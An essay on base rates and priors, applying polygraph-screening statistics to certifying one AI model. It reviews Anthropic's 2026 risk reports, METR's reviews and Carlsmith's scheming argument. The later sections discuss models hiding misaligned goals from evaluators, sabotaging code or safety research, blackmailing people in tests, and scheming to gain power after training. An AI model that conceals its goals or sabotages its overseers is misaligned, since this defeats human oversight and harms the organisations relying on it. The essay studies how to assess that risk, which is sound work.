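# Base rates and priors when certifying a single AI model

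## How do base rates work when people are screened for rare misconduct?

A base rate is the share of a population that has a given trait, such as the share of patients with a disease or of employees who sell secrets. Anyone who tests for a trait needs to know its base rate because, with the same test, a positive result is more likely to be false when the trait is rare. Doctors and security agencies have long dealt with this problem, and developers of artificial intelligence now face a related one. Before they release a new AI model, they test it for a tendency to act against the people it should serve, and they must decide how far to trust the result. But a security agency examines thousands of people, while a developer examines one model and then runs many copies of it. How much of the reasoning about base rates still applies to a single model depends on the assumptions behind that reasoning,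 which can be seen in the human case.

### Test results and Bayes' theorem

The sensitivity of a pass-or-fail test is the probability that it flags a bad case. Its specificity is the probability that it clears a good case, and one minus the specificity is the false positive rate. Sensitivity and specificity are probabilities of a test result given the truth about a person, such as the probability that a spy fails. Someone who has to act on a failed test needs to know the probability that the person who failed is a spy. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are bad. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are good.

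Sensitivity and specificity alone do not give the predictive values. The missing ingredient is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the test result comes in. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is so with the probability that it is not. (A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999.) In this form the theorem reads:

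posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the case is bad than if it is good. For a failed test, it equals the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For a passed test, it equals one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test. To see why, note that the probability that a person is a spy and fails equals the prior probability of a spy times the probability that a spy fails. It also equals the overall probability of a fail times the probability that someone who fails is a spy. The same equation holds for loyal people, and dividing the first equation by the second cancels the overall probability of a fail. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends this version to medical readers as the simpler one because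 it needs only one multiplication.

Few people multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio unprompted. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a study in which Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They were asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. Almost half answered 95%, and the average answer was 56%. Eleven of the 60 gave the right answer, which is about 2% if the test catches every real case. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so prior odds of 1 to 999 become posterior odds of 20 to 999.

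Tversky and Kahneman's own example concerns a single event, a hit-and-run by a cab at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12 to 17, or a 41% chance that the cab was Blue. The typical answer was 80%, the witness's reliability. When the researchers changed the story so that the companies were equal in size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell to 60%, although the arithmetic is the same. People seem readier to use a base rate when it suggests a cause, here careless Green drivers, than when it is only a count of cabs.

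### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin response during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the answers are true. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes an imaginary agency that uses such a test on all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiners have set the test to catch 80% of spies.

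Of the 10 spies, 8 fail and 2 pass. Of the 9,990 loyal employees, 1,598 fail and 8,392 pass. In total, 1,606 people fail, and about 0.5% of them, or 1 in 200, are spies. Of the 8,394 who pass, about 0.024%, or 1 in 4,200, are spies.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same figures. The prior odds of spying are 1 to 999. The false positive rate is 1,598 out of 9,990, or 16%, so a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.16 = 5, and the posterior odds are 5 to 999. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.84, a little under a quarter, which lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 4,200. A failed test is real evidence because it multiplies the odds of spying by five, but a person who fails is still almost certainly innocent.

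A passing result is easier to misread than a failing one. It cuts the risk that an employee is a spy to about a quarter, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.024%, but the final figure is low mostly because spies are rare. The National Research Council met officials in several agencies who thought that an employee who passes is "cleared". It considered this belief dangerous, especially because some agencies set their tests so that hardly anyone failed. Its example was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who would probably have passed for long enough to do considerable damage if he had taken three such tests over his 15 years of spying.

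Now suppose investigators give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. This time 4,800 fail, and 4,000 of those, or 83%, are guilty. The likelihood ratio is still 5, but the prior odds are now even. The test flags one innocent suspect for every five guilty ones, compared with 200 innocent employees for every spy. The ratio of innocent to guilty people flagged differs a thousandfold between the two groups, even though the test is the same. When the National Research Council varied the test's accuracy, the strictness of the pass mark and the base rate in turn, the base rate had by far the largest effect on this ratio.

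Real screening is harder than the example, in which the National Research Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The Council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, and it thought such results probably overstate examiners' accuracy in the field. The true base rate is also unknown. The Council could offer only rough bounds, based on one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, plus some allowance for spies who had not been caught or publicly named. It concluded that the rate of major threats in the security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. So the prior is partly a judgment even here, where there is a population to estimate it from.

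A screening test's sensitivity and specificity have no definite values until someone decides what the test is meant to detect. In the US Department of Energy's polygraph screening programme, 85 of the first 2,000 employees showed a significant response, and all 85 were cleared after they admitted minor lapses. They were false alarms if the target was espionage, assuming that none of them was hiding something worse. If the target was any breach of the rules, all 85 were hits, but the test presumably missed many others, because almost everyone with a clearance has committed some small breach. The National Research Council saw no sign of stable agreement on the target in any agency that used the polygraph for screening.

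### When a valid test does worse than no test

A test can be valid, in the sense that its results go with the trait, and still lower the number of correct decisions. Meehl and Rosen (1955) pointed this out in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, which dealt with psychological tests in clinics, where a psychologist might try to predict something as rare as suicide. They argued that a useful test must allow more correct decisions than the base rate allows by itself. They complained that most published tests could not be judged by this standard because their authors almost never reported base rates. They had also noticed colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy, and *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later looked for this confusion experimentally.

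The spy example shows how this happens. The National Research Council calculated the results for three pass marks, and the last row of the table adds the results of testing nobody and assuming everyone is loyal.

| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Spies among those who fail | Spies among those who pass | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.024% | 84% |
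| Catches 50% | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.052% | 97% |
| Catches 20% | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% | 0.080% | 99.5% |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Using no test gives the most correct decisions, with 10 mistakes compared with 1,600 for the first version of the test. A more lenient pass mark reduces the number of mistakes because far fewer loyal employees fail, but it also lets more spies through.

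The odds form of Bayes' rule shows exactly when using a test reduces the total number of errors. Treating everyone who fails as a spy corrects one error for each spy caught and creates one for each loyal employee flagged. The total falls only if spies outnumber loyal employees among those who fail, meaning that the posterior odds are better than even. With a likelihood ratio of 5, the prior odds must be better than 1 to 5, so the base rate must exceed one sixth. The base rate in the criminal case is above that threshold, but the rate among the laboratory staff is below it by a factor of more than 150.

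A plain count of mistakes ignores that some are worse than others. An agency may well think it worse to keep a spy than to suspect a loyal physicist. At posterior odds of 1 to 200, acting on a failed test makes sense if a missed spy does more than 200 times the harm of a false accusation. The National Research Council advised against deciding by such a calculation, because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur. Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests because a better, more expensive test can sort out the positives afterwards. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the National Research Council held that a fail should at most prompt a detailed investigation and should not be the basis for action against an employee. Screening for rare traits can therefore still be justified despite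 Meehl and Rosen's point, but not merely by showing that the test is better than guessing.

### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic is straightforward partly because it describes many distinct people. The 8 and the 1,598 are counts of people, so a percentage of those who fail is a share of actual people. The trait also varies among them, since 10 have it and 9,990 do not. This variation lets an agency speak of a base rate and use it as the prior for an employee about whom it knows nothing else. Hardly anyone objects to this step where records of frequency exist. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* takes the same step in its worked medical case, going from a disease that 0.1% of people carry to a prior of 0.001 for one patient.

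The example also assumes that people act nearly independently. Except in spy rings, learning that one employee sells secrets barely changes the probability that a colleague does. The test's errors are assumed to be nearly independent too. If each of the ten spies has a separate 20% chance of passing, two will pass on average, and the chance that all ten pass is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, so the agency can expect to catch at least one.

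Finally, the agency decides about each person separately. It can investigate one physicist while the other 9,999 employees keep working. If it wrongly clears or wrongly suspects her, it has made a mistake about one employee, and the total harm from the programme's errors is the sum of the harm from each such mistake.

### Models, instances and certification

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers called weights. A program combines some text with the weights in a long series of calculations and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps, over vast numbers of examples and practice tasks, until the output scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a list of rules, and developers cannot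 simply read from the weights what the system will do in a new situation, which is a large part of why they test it. Here, "model" means one trained set of weights.

A developer can copy a model's weights exactly and run them on thousands of machines at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions and conversation. One instance may be repairing a company's billing software while another helps a student with French verbs. Instances have the same weights but are given different text. Each instance also picks words partly by chance, so two instances with identical text can still give different answers. In ordinary use, conversations do not change the weights.

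Certifying a model means deciding, from tests and other evidence, that its developer may deploy it for real use. The counterpart of espionage is misalignment. A model is misaligned if it has a disposition to act against what its developers and users legitimately intend, other than by honest mistake. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have not yet arisen, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Only running copies of the model, called instances, can be tested, but the certificate applies to the weights and so to every instance later started from them. In Bayes' theorem, the hypothesis becomes "this model is misaligned" and the evidence is a pass or a fail. A prior probability for this one model replaces the 1 in 1,000, though it is unclear what such a probability means without a workforce to count.

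## What is the probability about when there is only one model?

A developer who puts the probability of misalignment at 0.1% could mean how often the model misbehaves, how often this kind of training goes wrong, or how likely they think it is that this particular set of weights is misaligned. These numbers can differ widely when there is only one model. The distinction hardly mattered in the spy example, because the share of spies on the staff also served as the prior for each employee.

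### Three quantities with one name

The misbehaviour rate is the share of tasks or instances in which a model acts against its developers or users. The rerun rate is the share of training runs of the same kind that would produce a misaligned model. The degree of belief is how likely someone thinks it is that this model is misaligned, given what they know.

Suppose a developer trains ten models by one recipe, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and shuffle the training examples. One of the ten is disposed to falsify accounts whenever its instructions rule out an audit, as they do in one task in 1,000. The other nine are fine. Without knowing which model is bad, the developer picks one at random and tests it, and it fails. As with the polygraph, a fail is five times as probable for a bad model as for a good one.

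The rerun rate is still 10% after the test. The developer's degree of belief also started at 10%, but the failed test raised it to 36% by moving the odds from 1:9 to 5:9. The misbehaviour rate is 0.1% if the developer picked the bad model and zero if not. The chance that the next task goes wrong is the degree of belief multiplied by the bad model's misbehaviour rate, so it is 36% of 0.1%, or about 1 in 2,800.

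A low rate of misbehaviour does not imply a low probability of misalignment. Misalignment is a disposition, and a model that would falsify accounts in one task in 1,000 has it fully. Similarly, a spy who hands over documents on four days a year is disloyal all year, even though she does honest work on 99% of her days. An evaluator who has caught the model falsifying accounts may be almost certain that it is misaligned, even though it behaves well 99.9% of the time and even if the training recipe rarely produces misaligned models.

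In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) divides theories of probability into "groupist" ones, which treat it as a feature of groups, and "individualist" ones, which attach it to single cases. The misbehaviour rate belongs to a group of tasks and the rerun rate to a group of training runs, while a certificate is about one model. People often treat a group's frequency as an individual's risk without noticing. When the actress Angelina Jolie explained her preventive mastectomy in 2013, she wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave "up to 87%" for women with the type of faulty gene she carried. It was a frequency among carriers, and he asks whether she or her doctor was right to read it as her own risk.

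### Which group does a model belong to?

Estimating a probability for one member of a group from the group's frequency requires choosing the group. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and people with tuberculosis die at different rates, and Smith belongs to all three groups and many others. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named this the problem of the reference class, which is the set of cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability for a single case. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

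That advice is hard to follow for an AI model. Suppose investigators have examined 40 frontier models, the most capable of their day, and judged 4 of them misaligned. Five of the 40 came from the developer that now wants to release a new model, and the investigators judged none of those five misaligned. The developer has also used its new training recipe on ten small models, and three of them were misaligned. The prior for the new model is 10%, 0% or 30%, depending on which group serves as the reference class.

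The 40 frontier models are the largest class, but they come from different companies and training methods. The developer's own models have more in common with the new one, but there are only five. Even if one in five of the developer's models were misaligned, it would still produce five good ones in a row about a third of the time. The small reruns are closest in method, but a disposition that appears in a small model may not appear in a large one, and one that appears in a large model may not appear in a small one. A full-scale rerun would be the best comparison, but it would cost about as much as the original training, so the class of full-scale reruns usually contains only the model in question.

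The rerun rate depends partly on what the person quoting it chooses to hold fixed, because even "the same recipe" is a loose description. If a rerun repeats everything, including the random numbers and the order of every calculation, it produces the same weights, so the rate is either 0% or 100%. Changing the random numbers gives one rate, and changing some of the training data as well may give another.

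Dawid shows that even unlimited data would not settle which rate to use for an individual case. He imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam, and unlimited records of exam results. Karl's risk of failing could be his own failure rate in other exams, the failure rate of other students in statistics, or his failure rate over many attempts at this exam. Each figure is reasonable for someone who knows only that figure, and they will usually differ. Someone with all the records ought to use all of them, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how.

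In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the main alternatives to defining probability as frequency either face versions of the same problem or constrain the probabilities too little to be any use as a guide. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. John Smith then has no unconditional probability of reaching sixty-one, but he has one probability given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is also consumptive. Likewise, a developer's "0.1%" is incomplete without a condition, such as "given only that the model came from this recipe". Stating the condition does not settle which one to use, but it does show readers which one the developer chose.

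*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence, meaning a degree of belief, does not settle which facts ought to constrain it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make a great many predictions at once, such as a bank that scores a million borrowers. It also argues that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, which is what a developer with one model to certify has.

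### Frequentists, propensity theorists and Bayesians

To a strict frequentist, a probability is the value that a relative frequency approaches as trials continue indefinitely. Richard von Mises, who built a mathematical theory on this idea, held that "the probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. On this view the misbehaviour rate is a probability, because a developer can give a model as many tasks as it likes. The rerun rate arguably qualifies too, because people can actually repeat training if they pay for it. Some frequentists justify one-off probabilities by imagining repetitions of the Earth's entire weather, which Dawid finds closer to science fiction than to science. The statement that this model is misaligned has no probability, because it is either true or false and, as Spanos (2010) explains, frequentist testing attaches no probability to a hypothesis.

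This position stops people from passing off a hunch as a measurement, though it may sound like an evasion. A milder version does not depend on what "probability" means. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, quotes Egon Pearson, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, on why he and Jerzy Neyman worked without priors. They knew that prior information mattered, but thought it could so rarely be given sure numbers that they preferred methods that did not need them. That worry applies fully to a new AI model.

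Propensity theorists, following Karl Popper, say that a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. Arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever eats it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a training recipe can have a propensity to produce misaligned models, and a finished model can have a propensity to misbehave when given a certain text, since it picks its words partly by chance. But a certifier asks whether a model is misaligned after training, when no chance process remains that could make the weights misaligned or not, so any propensity at that point is 0 or 1.

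This theory also has trouble with the inverse probabilities that Bayes' theorem is used to calculate. *The propensity theory* (2007) lists this difficulty, known as Humphreys' problem, as one of two standing problems for the theory, along with the reference class. Propensities run from causes to effects. A misaligned model may have a propensity to fail a test, but failing the test can't have caused misalignment that was already there. So the probability a certifier wants, that a model is misaligned given that it failed, can't be a propensity.

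Bayesians take the probability to be a degree of belief, usually connected with the odds at which a person would bet. People can be uncertain about settled facts. One of Dawid's examples is Barack Obama's remark, three days after he announced Osama bin Laden's death, that the raid had been "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was already either in the compound or not, so the number is most naturally read as a description of how much the president and his advisers knew. The facts about a trained model are likewise settled, even when people are uncertain about them. The drawback of this interpretation is that two informed people can hold different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

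Frequencies can still constrain these beliefs, as Bruno de Finetti showed using the idea of exchangeability. A person treats a series of training runs as exchangeable if the order of good and bad runs makes no difference to how probable they think the series is. They consider "good, good, bad" exactly as probable as "bad, good, good", and likewise for longer series. De Finetti proved that such a person must expect the share of bad runs to settle at some value in the long run. If they learned only that value, they would have to use it as the probability that any single run is bad. So a Bayesian may use the rerun rate as the prior for one model, as long as nothing they know distinguishes this run from the others.

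A developer usually knows something that sets its model apart from the class. It has watched the training and may have chosen this run for release because it looked best. Dawid makes the same point about Karl: once an observer learns that Karl is particularly bright, the class's failure rate is no longer the right figure for him, although it is still right for the class. Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, accordingly distinguishes being permitted to set a probability equal to a base rate from being required to. Levi also allows for indeterminate probabilities, where a person has no single number, and that may be the honest position on a new model.

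### The polygraph numbers again, for one model

Suppose a developer nevertheless settles on a prior of 0.1% and has a test exactly as good as the National Research Council's imaginary polygraph at its strictest pass mark. The arithmetic is the same as for one employee, so the probability of misalignment is again about 0.5% after a fail and 0.024% after a pass. Other priors give other results:

| Prior | After a fail | After a pass |
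|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0024% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.024% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 36% | 2.6% |

One test result does little to settle a disagreement about the prior, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If two people's odds differed a hundredfold before the test, they still differ a hundredfold afterwards.

In the security agency, eight of the people who failed were spies, and an investigator with enough time could find them. The same 0.5% describes a different situation here, because only one model failed and there is no group to search. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 instances and, for simplicity, that they all share the disposition of the weights. Each posterior then applies to the whole deployment. At 0.5%, there is a 1 in 200 chance that all 10,000 instances are misaligned, and otherwise none are. The average is 50 misaligned instances, but that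 can't be the actual number.

The test's accuracy also needs a reference class. For the polygraph, 80% meant the share of spies who would fail. For a model, it could mean the share of misaligned models of some specified kind that would fail, or the chance that this model would fail if evaluators ran the test on it repeatedly. These two figures can be very different. A test might catch four out of five misaligned models and miss the fifth every time, because it never creates the conditions in which that model misbehaves. A developer with the fifth model could not rely on the 80% figure and would have no way of knowing that.

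### Judging a pass without a prior

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed an account of evidence that needs no prior. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), a claim must pass a test that would probably have found it false, or flawed in a specific way, if and only if it is. That probability is the test's severity. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* quotes a more formal definition by Mayo and Spanos, which requires that the result agree with the claim and that the test would very probably have produced a result agreeing less well if the claim were false.

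When a model passes, the test's severity for the claim "this model is not misaligned" is the probability that a misaligned model would have failed. With the polygraph's strictest pass mark, that probability is 80%. With the most lenient mark it is only 20%, so a pass is poor evidence. Among the agency's staff, the lenient mark gave more correct decisions than the strict one, but only because it failed hardly anyone. Severity is a good way to detect this problem, because a test that every model passes has a severity of zero, however safe the models are.

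Severity is easiest to judge when the flaw is specific. "Misaligned" covers both models that misbehave almost everywhere and models that misbehave only under rare conditions. If a test would catch every model of the first kind and none of the second, calling its overall severity 80% assumes that four in five misaligned models are of the first kind. That assumption is a prior. A frequentist can avoid it by reporting severity separately for each kind, here 100% and 0%, which is also more informative.

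Bayesians object that severity ignores base rates. The philosopher Colin Howson used a disease test much like the one in the question put to the Harvard doctors. Someone picked at random who tests positive is probably healthy, yet the hypothesis that they are ill has passed what looks like a severe test. Howson called Mayo's reasoning "demonstrably unsound". Mayo replied that a frequentist who knows the prevalence and has picked the person at random will use the prevalence like anyone else, and Dethier finds that she is right about this. Hypothesis tests are for situations where no such frequency is available.

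The question is harder when no random draw settles it. In Mayo's *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a student called Isaac comes from a town where one student in 1,000 is ready for college, and he gets scores that an unready student would get only 5% of the time. Given the town's base rate, the probability that he is ready is still only about 2%. Mayo denies that the town's rate is Isaac's probability, even if he was picked at random, and calls the inference from one to the other "fallacious probabilistic instantiation". Her opponent Peter Achinstein grants that it would be a fallacy if probability meant relative frequency, but he uses the word to mean the degree of belief that the evidence justifies. Mayo answers that a low score would make Isaac look even less ready, so on Achinstein's approach no result of this test could count as showing that he is ready.

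A reader of the post pointed out that Isaac probably took the test because he thought he was ready, so he was not a random draw from the town. A model put forward for release is not a random draw either, because its developer chose it.

Mayo's complaint is serious for a developer who is confident from the start. With a prior of 0.1% that the model is unsound, the developer is 99.98% sure that it is sound after a pass and 99.5% sure after a fail. If the rule is to release any model that is more probably sound than not, the test cannot prevent the release. Dethier compares this confidence to that of a man who throws away his lottery ticket because more than 10,000 were sold. The man is almost certainly right that his ticket lost, but he would have thrown away the winning ticket for the same reason.

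A Bayesian can reply that the threshold for certification should depend on the possible harm, rather than being set at even odds. If a misaligned model could do enough harm, a 0.5% risk is too high and a 0.024% risk may be acceptable, so the test result determines whether to certify the model. Dethier concludes that examples like Isaac's will not change anyone's mind on either side. A certifier may not need to choose between the two views. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) treats being well tested and being highly probable as different goals, and a certifier has reason to want both. Severity helps the certifier judge whether the test was any good, and a posterior helps them judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

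### Does a prior need a population?

A base rate is a share of a population, so a single model has no base rate of misalignment, just as a single employee has none. Some people would wrongly conclude that base rates are irrelevant to the model and that there is nothing to put into Bayes' theorem.

Bayes' theorem still applies when there is only one model. Its proof doesn't depend on counting cases, so we can replace "this employee is a spy" and "she fails" with "this model is misaligned" and "it fails" without changing the rest of the proof. The theorem requires a prior but not a population. Obama's advisers could have revised their estimate after seeing a new photograph, even though they had no population of compounds of which 55% contained bin Laden.

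A decision can depend on a prior even if the developer never states one. Suppose a developer scraps a model after it fails one test with a likelihood ratio of 5, because the model is now more probably misaligned than not. That reasoning is sound only if the prior probability of misalignment was above one in six. A developer who dismisses the same result as a probable false alarm has assumed that it was below one in six. A frequentist could avoid both assumptions by adopting a fixed rule, such as releasing only models that pass a test that catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 16% of aligned ones. This rule is defensible, but its error rates alone are not enough to work out how risky the released models are. If half of the models tested are misaligned, 19% of those that pass will be too, but if only one in 1,000 is misaligned, 0.024% of those that pass will be.

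Without a population, however, the prior can't be measured by counting. The National Research Council could not count all the spies either, but it had known cases and a workforce from which to set rough bounds. An agency can also find out later that its prior was wrong. If it investigated everyone who failed and found 80 spies where it expected 8, it would know that it had badly underestimated the number of spies.

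The outcome for a single model can't show whether the prior was right. If the model turns out to be misaligned, a prior of 0.1% may have been unreasonable, or it may have been reasonable and the developer unlucky. If the model turns out to be sound, that fits a prior of 0.1% and a prior of 20% almost equally well. People can check a weather forecaster's "30%" against hundreds of days, but a developer may release only a few models a year. Even a record of 20 certified models that all proved sound would barely favour a misalignment rate of one in 1,000 over one in 100, because that record would occur 98% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher one.

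## Where could a prior for one model come from?

A developer that can't count misaligned models has to build its prior from indirect evidence, which can come from how earlier models behaved, theories of what training tends to produce, or the training itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its reasoning in several risk reports in 2026, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed some of it. Anthropic mostly states its conclusions in words such as "very low" instead of numbers, but readers can still check its arguments.

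### The record of earlier models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether the company's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, might act on its own to damage an organisation that uses it, for example by hiding a weakness in the organisation's code or distorting its safety research. Under the heading "Prior expectations", Anthropic claims that any model it trains by its current methods in the near future is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". "Coherent" here means that the model would pursue a goal flexibly across very different situations and try to hide it from people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all of the company's models, makes the same case in nearly the same words.

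The claim rests mainly on an argument from continuity. Many people have used Anthropic's earlier models, including Opus 4.6's immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, sometimes for high-stakes work. If one of those models had been pursuing a misaligned goal, someone would probably have seen warning signs, and nobody has. Anthropic infers that its training tends to produce models without such goals. Opus 4.6 is close to Opus 4.5 in training and capability, so it very probably has no such goal either.

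This argument uses the developer's own models as the reference class, but simply counting them would give it little support. Someone who doesn't know what share of a developer's models go wrong might start by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally probable. After n good models in a row, Laplace's rule of succession would then give the next one a 1 in n + 2 chance of being bad. That chance is 1 in 12, or about 8%, after ten good models, and it would take nearly a thousand to reach 0.1%. So the confidence in Opus 4.6 comes mostly from the judgement that it is almost the same kind of model as Opus 4.5, and only a little from the length of the record.

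Anthropic says the argument works only if the developer has experience of deploying a similarly trained model, that model is not dramatically less capable than the new one, and nobody has seen significant warning signs in it despite looking hard. For this reason, Anthropic says it can't use the argument to declare all its future models safe in advance. The argument can also fail for two nearly identical models if someone tampers with the second model's training data. Anthropic has defences against such tampering but can't rule it out.

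### Could the earlier models have hidden it?

A clean record is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have spoiled it. A security agency that has never caught a spy may have no spies or may have careful ones. Anthropic grants that a model could in principle decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing suspicious for many months after release. It thinks this is very unlikely for models up to the level of early 2026, because it would expect clumsier failures to come first and reveal the danger. It also takes some reassurance from limited interpretability work, which examines a model's internal calculations as well as its output.

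How much a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to show warning signs. As an invented example, suppose someone gave Opus 4.5 a 10% chance of being misaligned before its release, and that an aligned model would certainly leave a clean record. If a misaligned model would have shown warning signs with 95% probability, the clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.6%. If a misaligned model would have shown signs with only 20% probability, the same record lowers it only to 8%.

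The result then has to carry over to the next model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the changes in training were large enough to make Opus 4.5's record irrelevant, in which case the original 10% prior applies again. With the better detection rate, the prior for Opus 4.6 is 1.5%. If the chance is 50% instead, the prior is about 5%. Most of the 1.5% comes from the possibility that the old record doesn't apply, so more months of good behaviour from Opus 4.5 would hardly reduce it.

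Anthropic had to make an adjustment of this sort two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It reported a larger jump in capability from Opus 4.6 than between previous releases, so it gave the continuity argument less weight. It still counted the argument as some evidence, because it judged that the parts of model development that matter most for alignment had stayed similar enough. It withheld some of the detail to protect its intellectual property. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

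In the April update, Anthropic also turns the premise about hiding into a plain assertion. It believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide a coherent misaligned goal across a very large volume of use. This may well be right, but the claim gets harder to defend with each generation. When Anthropic assesses a successor to Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview becomes one of the predecessors, and it is much more capable than the models Anthropic first made the argument about. Each clean model added to the record is therefore less informative than the one before.

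### METR's reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR had access to an unredacted version of the report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It rated the claim about prior expectations "mostly agree" but found significant issues in the reasoning.

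METR did not think that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the changes between the two models were too significant. It based this on what Anthropic had told it privately about changes in scale and training, and on its own measurements of the models' abilities, which it called very uncertain. It wanted Anthropic to support the claim of similarity with experiments, for example by showing that changes of the same size had had little effect on alignment in the past. METR classed this as a minor issue because it was very unlikely to alter the report's conclusion.

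METR considered another gap more serious. Anthropic's discussion of how a misaligned goal might arise concentrates on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts practice tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever scored well. METR pointed out that misalignment could also come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, or from fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Anthropic's April update does list pretraining as a possible source, and names it as the root cause of one known fault, the tendency of Claude models to blackmail people in some tests.

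The most consequential disagreement is over whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from its tests. Anthropic claimed this was very unlikely, and METR's verdict on that claim was "uncertain". The claim is officially about the tests, but it is hard to separate from the prior. The continuity argument is strongest if Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are very similar. But the more similar they are, the more any doubt about whether Opus 4.6 could hide a goal also applies to Opus 4.5, which weakens its clean record as evidence. A developer that multiplies a low prior by a favourable test result may be relying twice on the assumption that its models can't hide their goals.

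METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its agreement if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use this evidence, but a developer certifying a model before release does not have it yet.

METR also uses evidence from earlier models to judge later ones. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the older models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which would never appear in the written reasoning that evaluators read. It still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models. Both organisations therefore assume some similarity between successive models, but they disagree about how much can be inferred from one model about the next.

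### A theoretical estimate and a dispute about counting

The record of past models is least helpful for a model unlike any before it. For that case, theorists have tried to work out what to expect from how training works. The best-known estimate is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a model that pursues goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme, which includes understanding that it is a model in training. The estimate assumes that developers train the model by the standard methods of the time, without special measures against scheming.

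These conditions make the number hard to apply to a particular model. Carlsmith was not estimating the chance that an existing product is a schemer, and a model whose developer takes measures against scheming does not meet his conditions. His hypothesis is also narrower than misalignment, because a model can be disposed to falsify accounts without planning to gain power. A developer whose model meets the conditions, and who accepts Carlsmith's reasoning, should therefore put the probability of any kind of misalignment above 25%.

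One of Carlsmith's reasons for taking scheming seriously is a counting argument. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model whose goal is to do its tasks well will score highly. So will a model whose goal is to fill the world with copies of itself, to make a particular company dominant, or to achieve almost anything else that takes a long time, as long as it understands that a high score now will help it later. The long-term goals that produce good behaviour as a means to something else vastly outnumber the goals that produce it for its own sake. If training picks more or less blindly among goals that score well, the resulting model will probably be a schemer.

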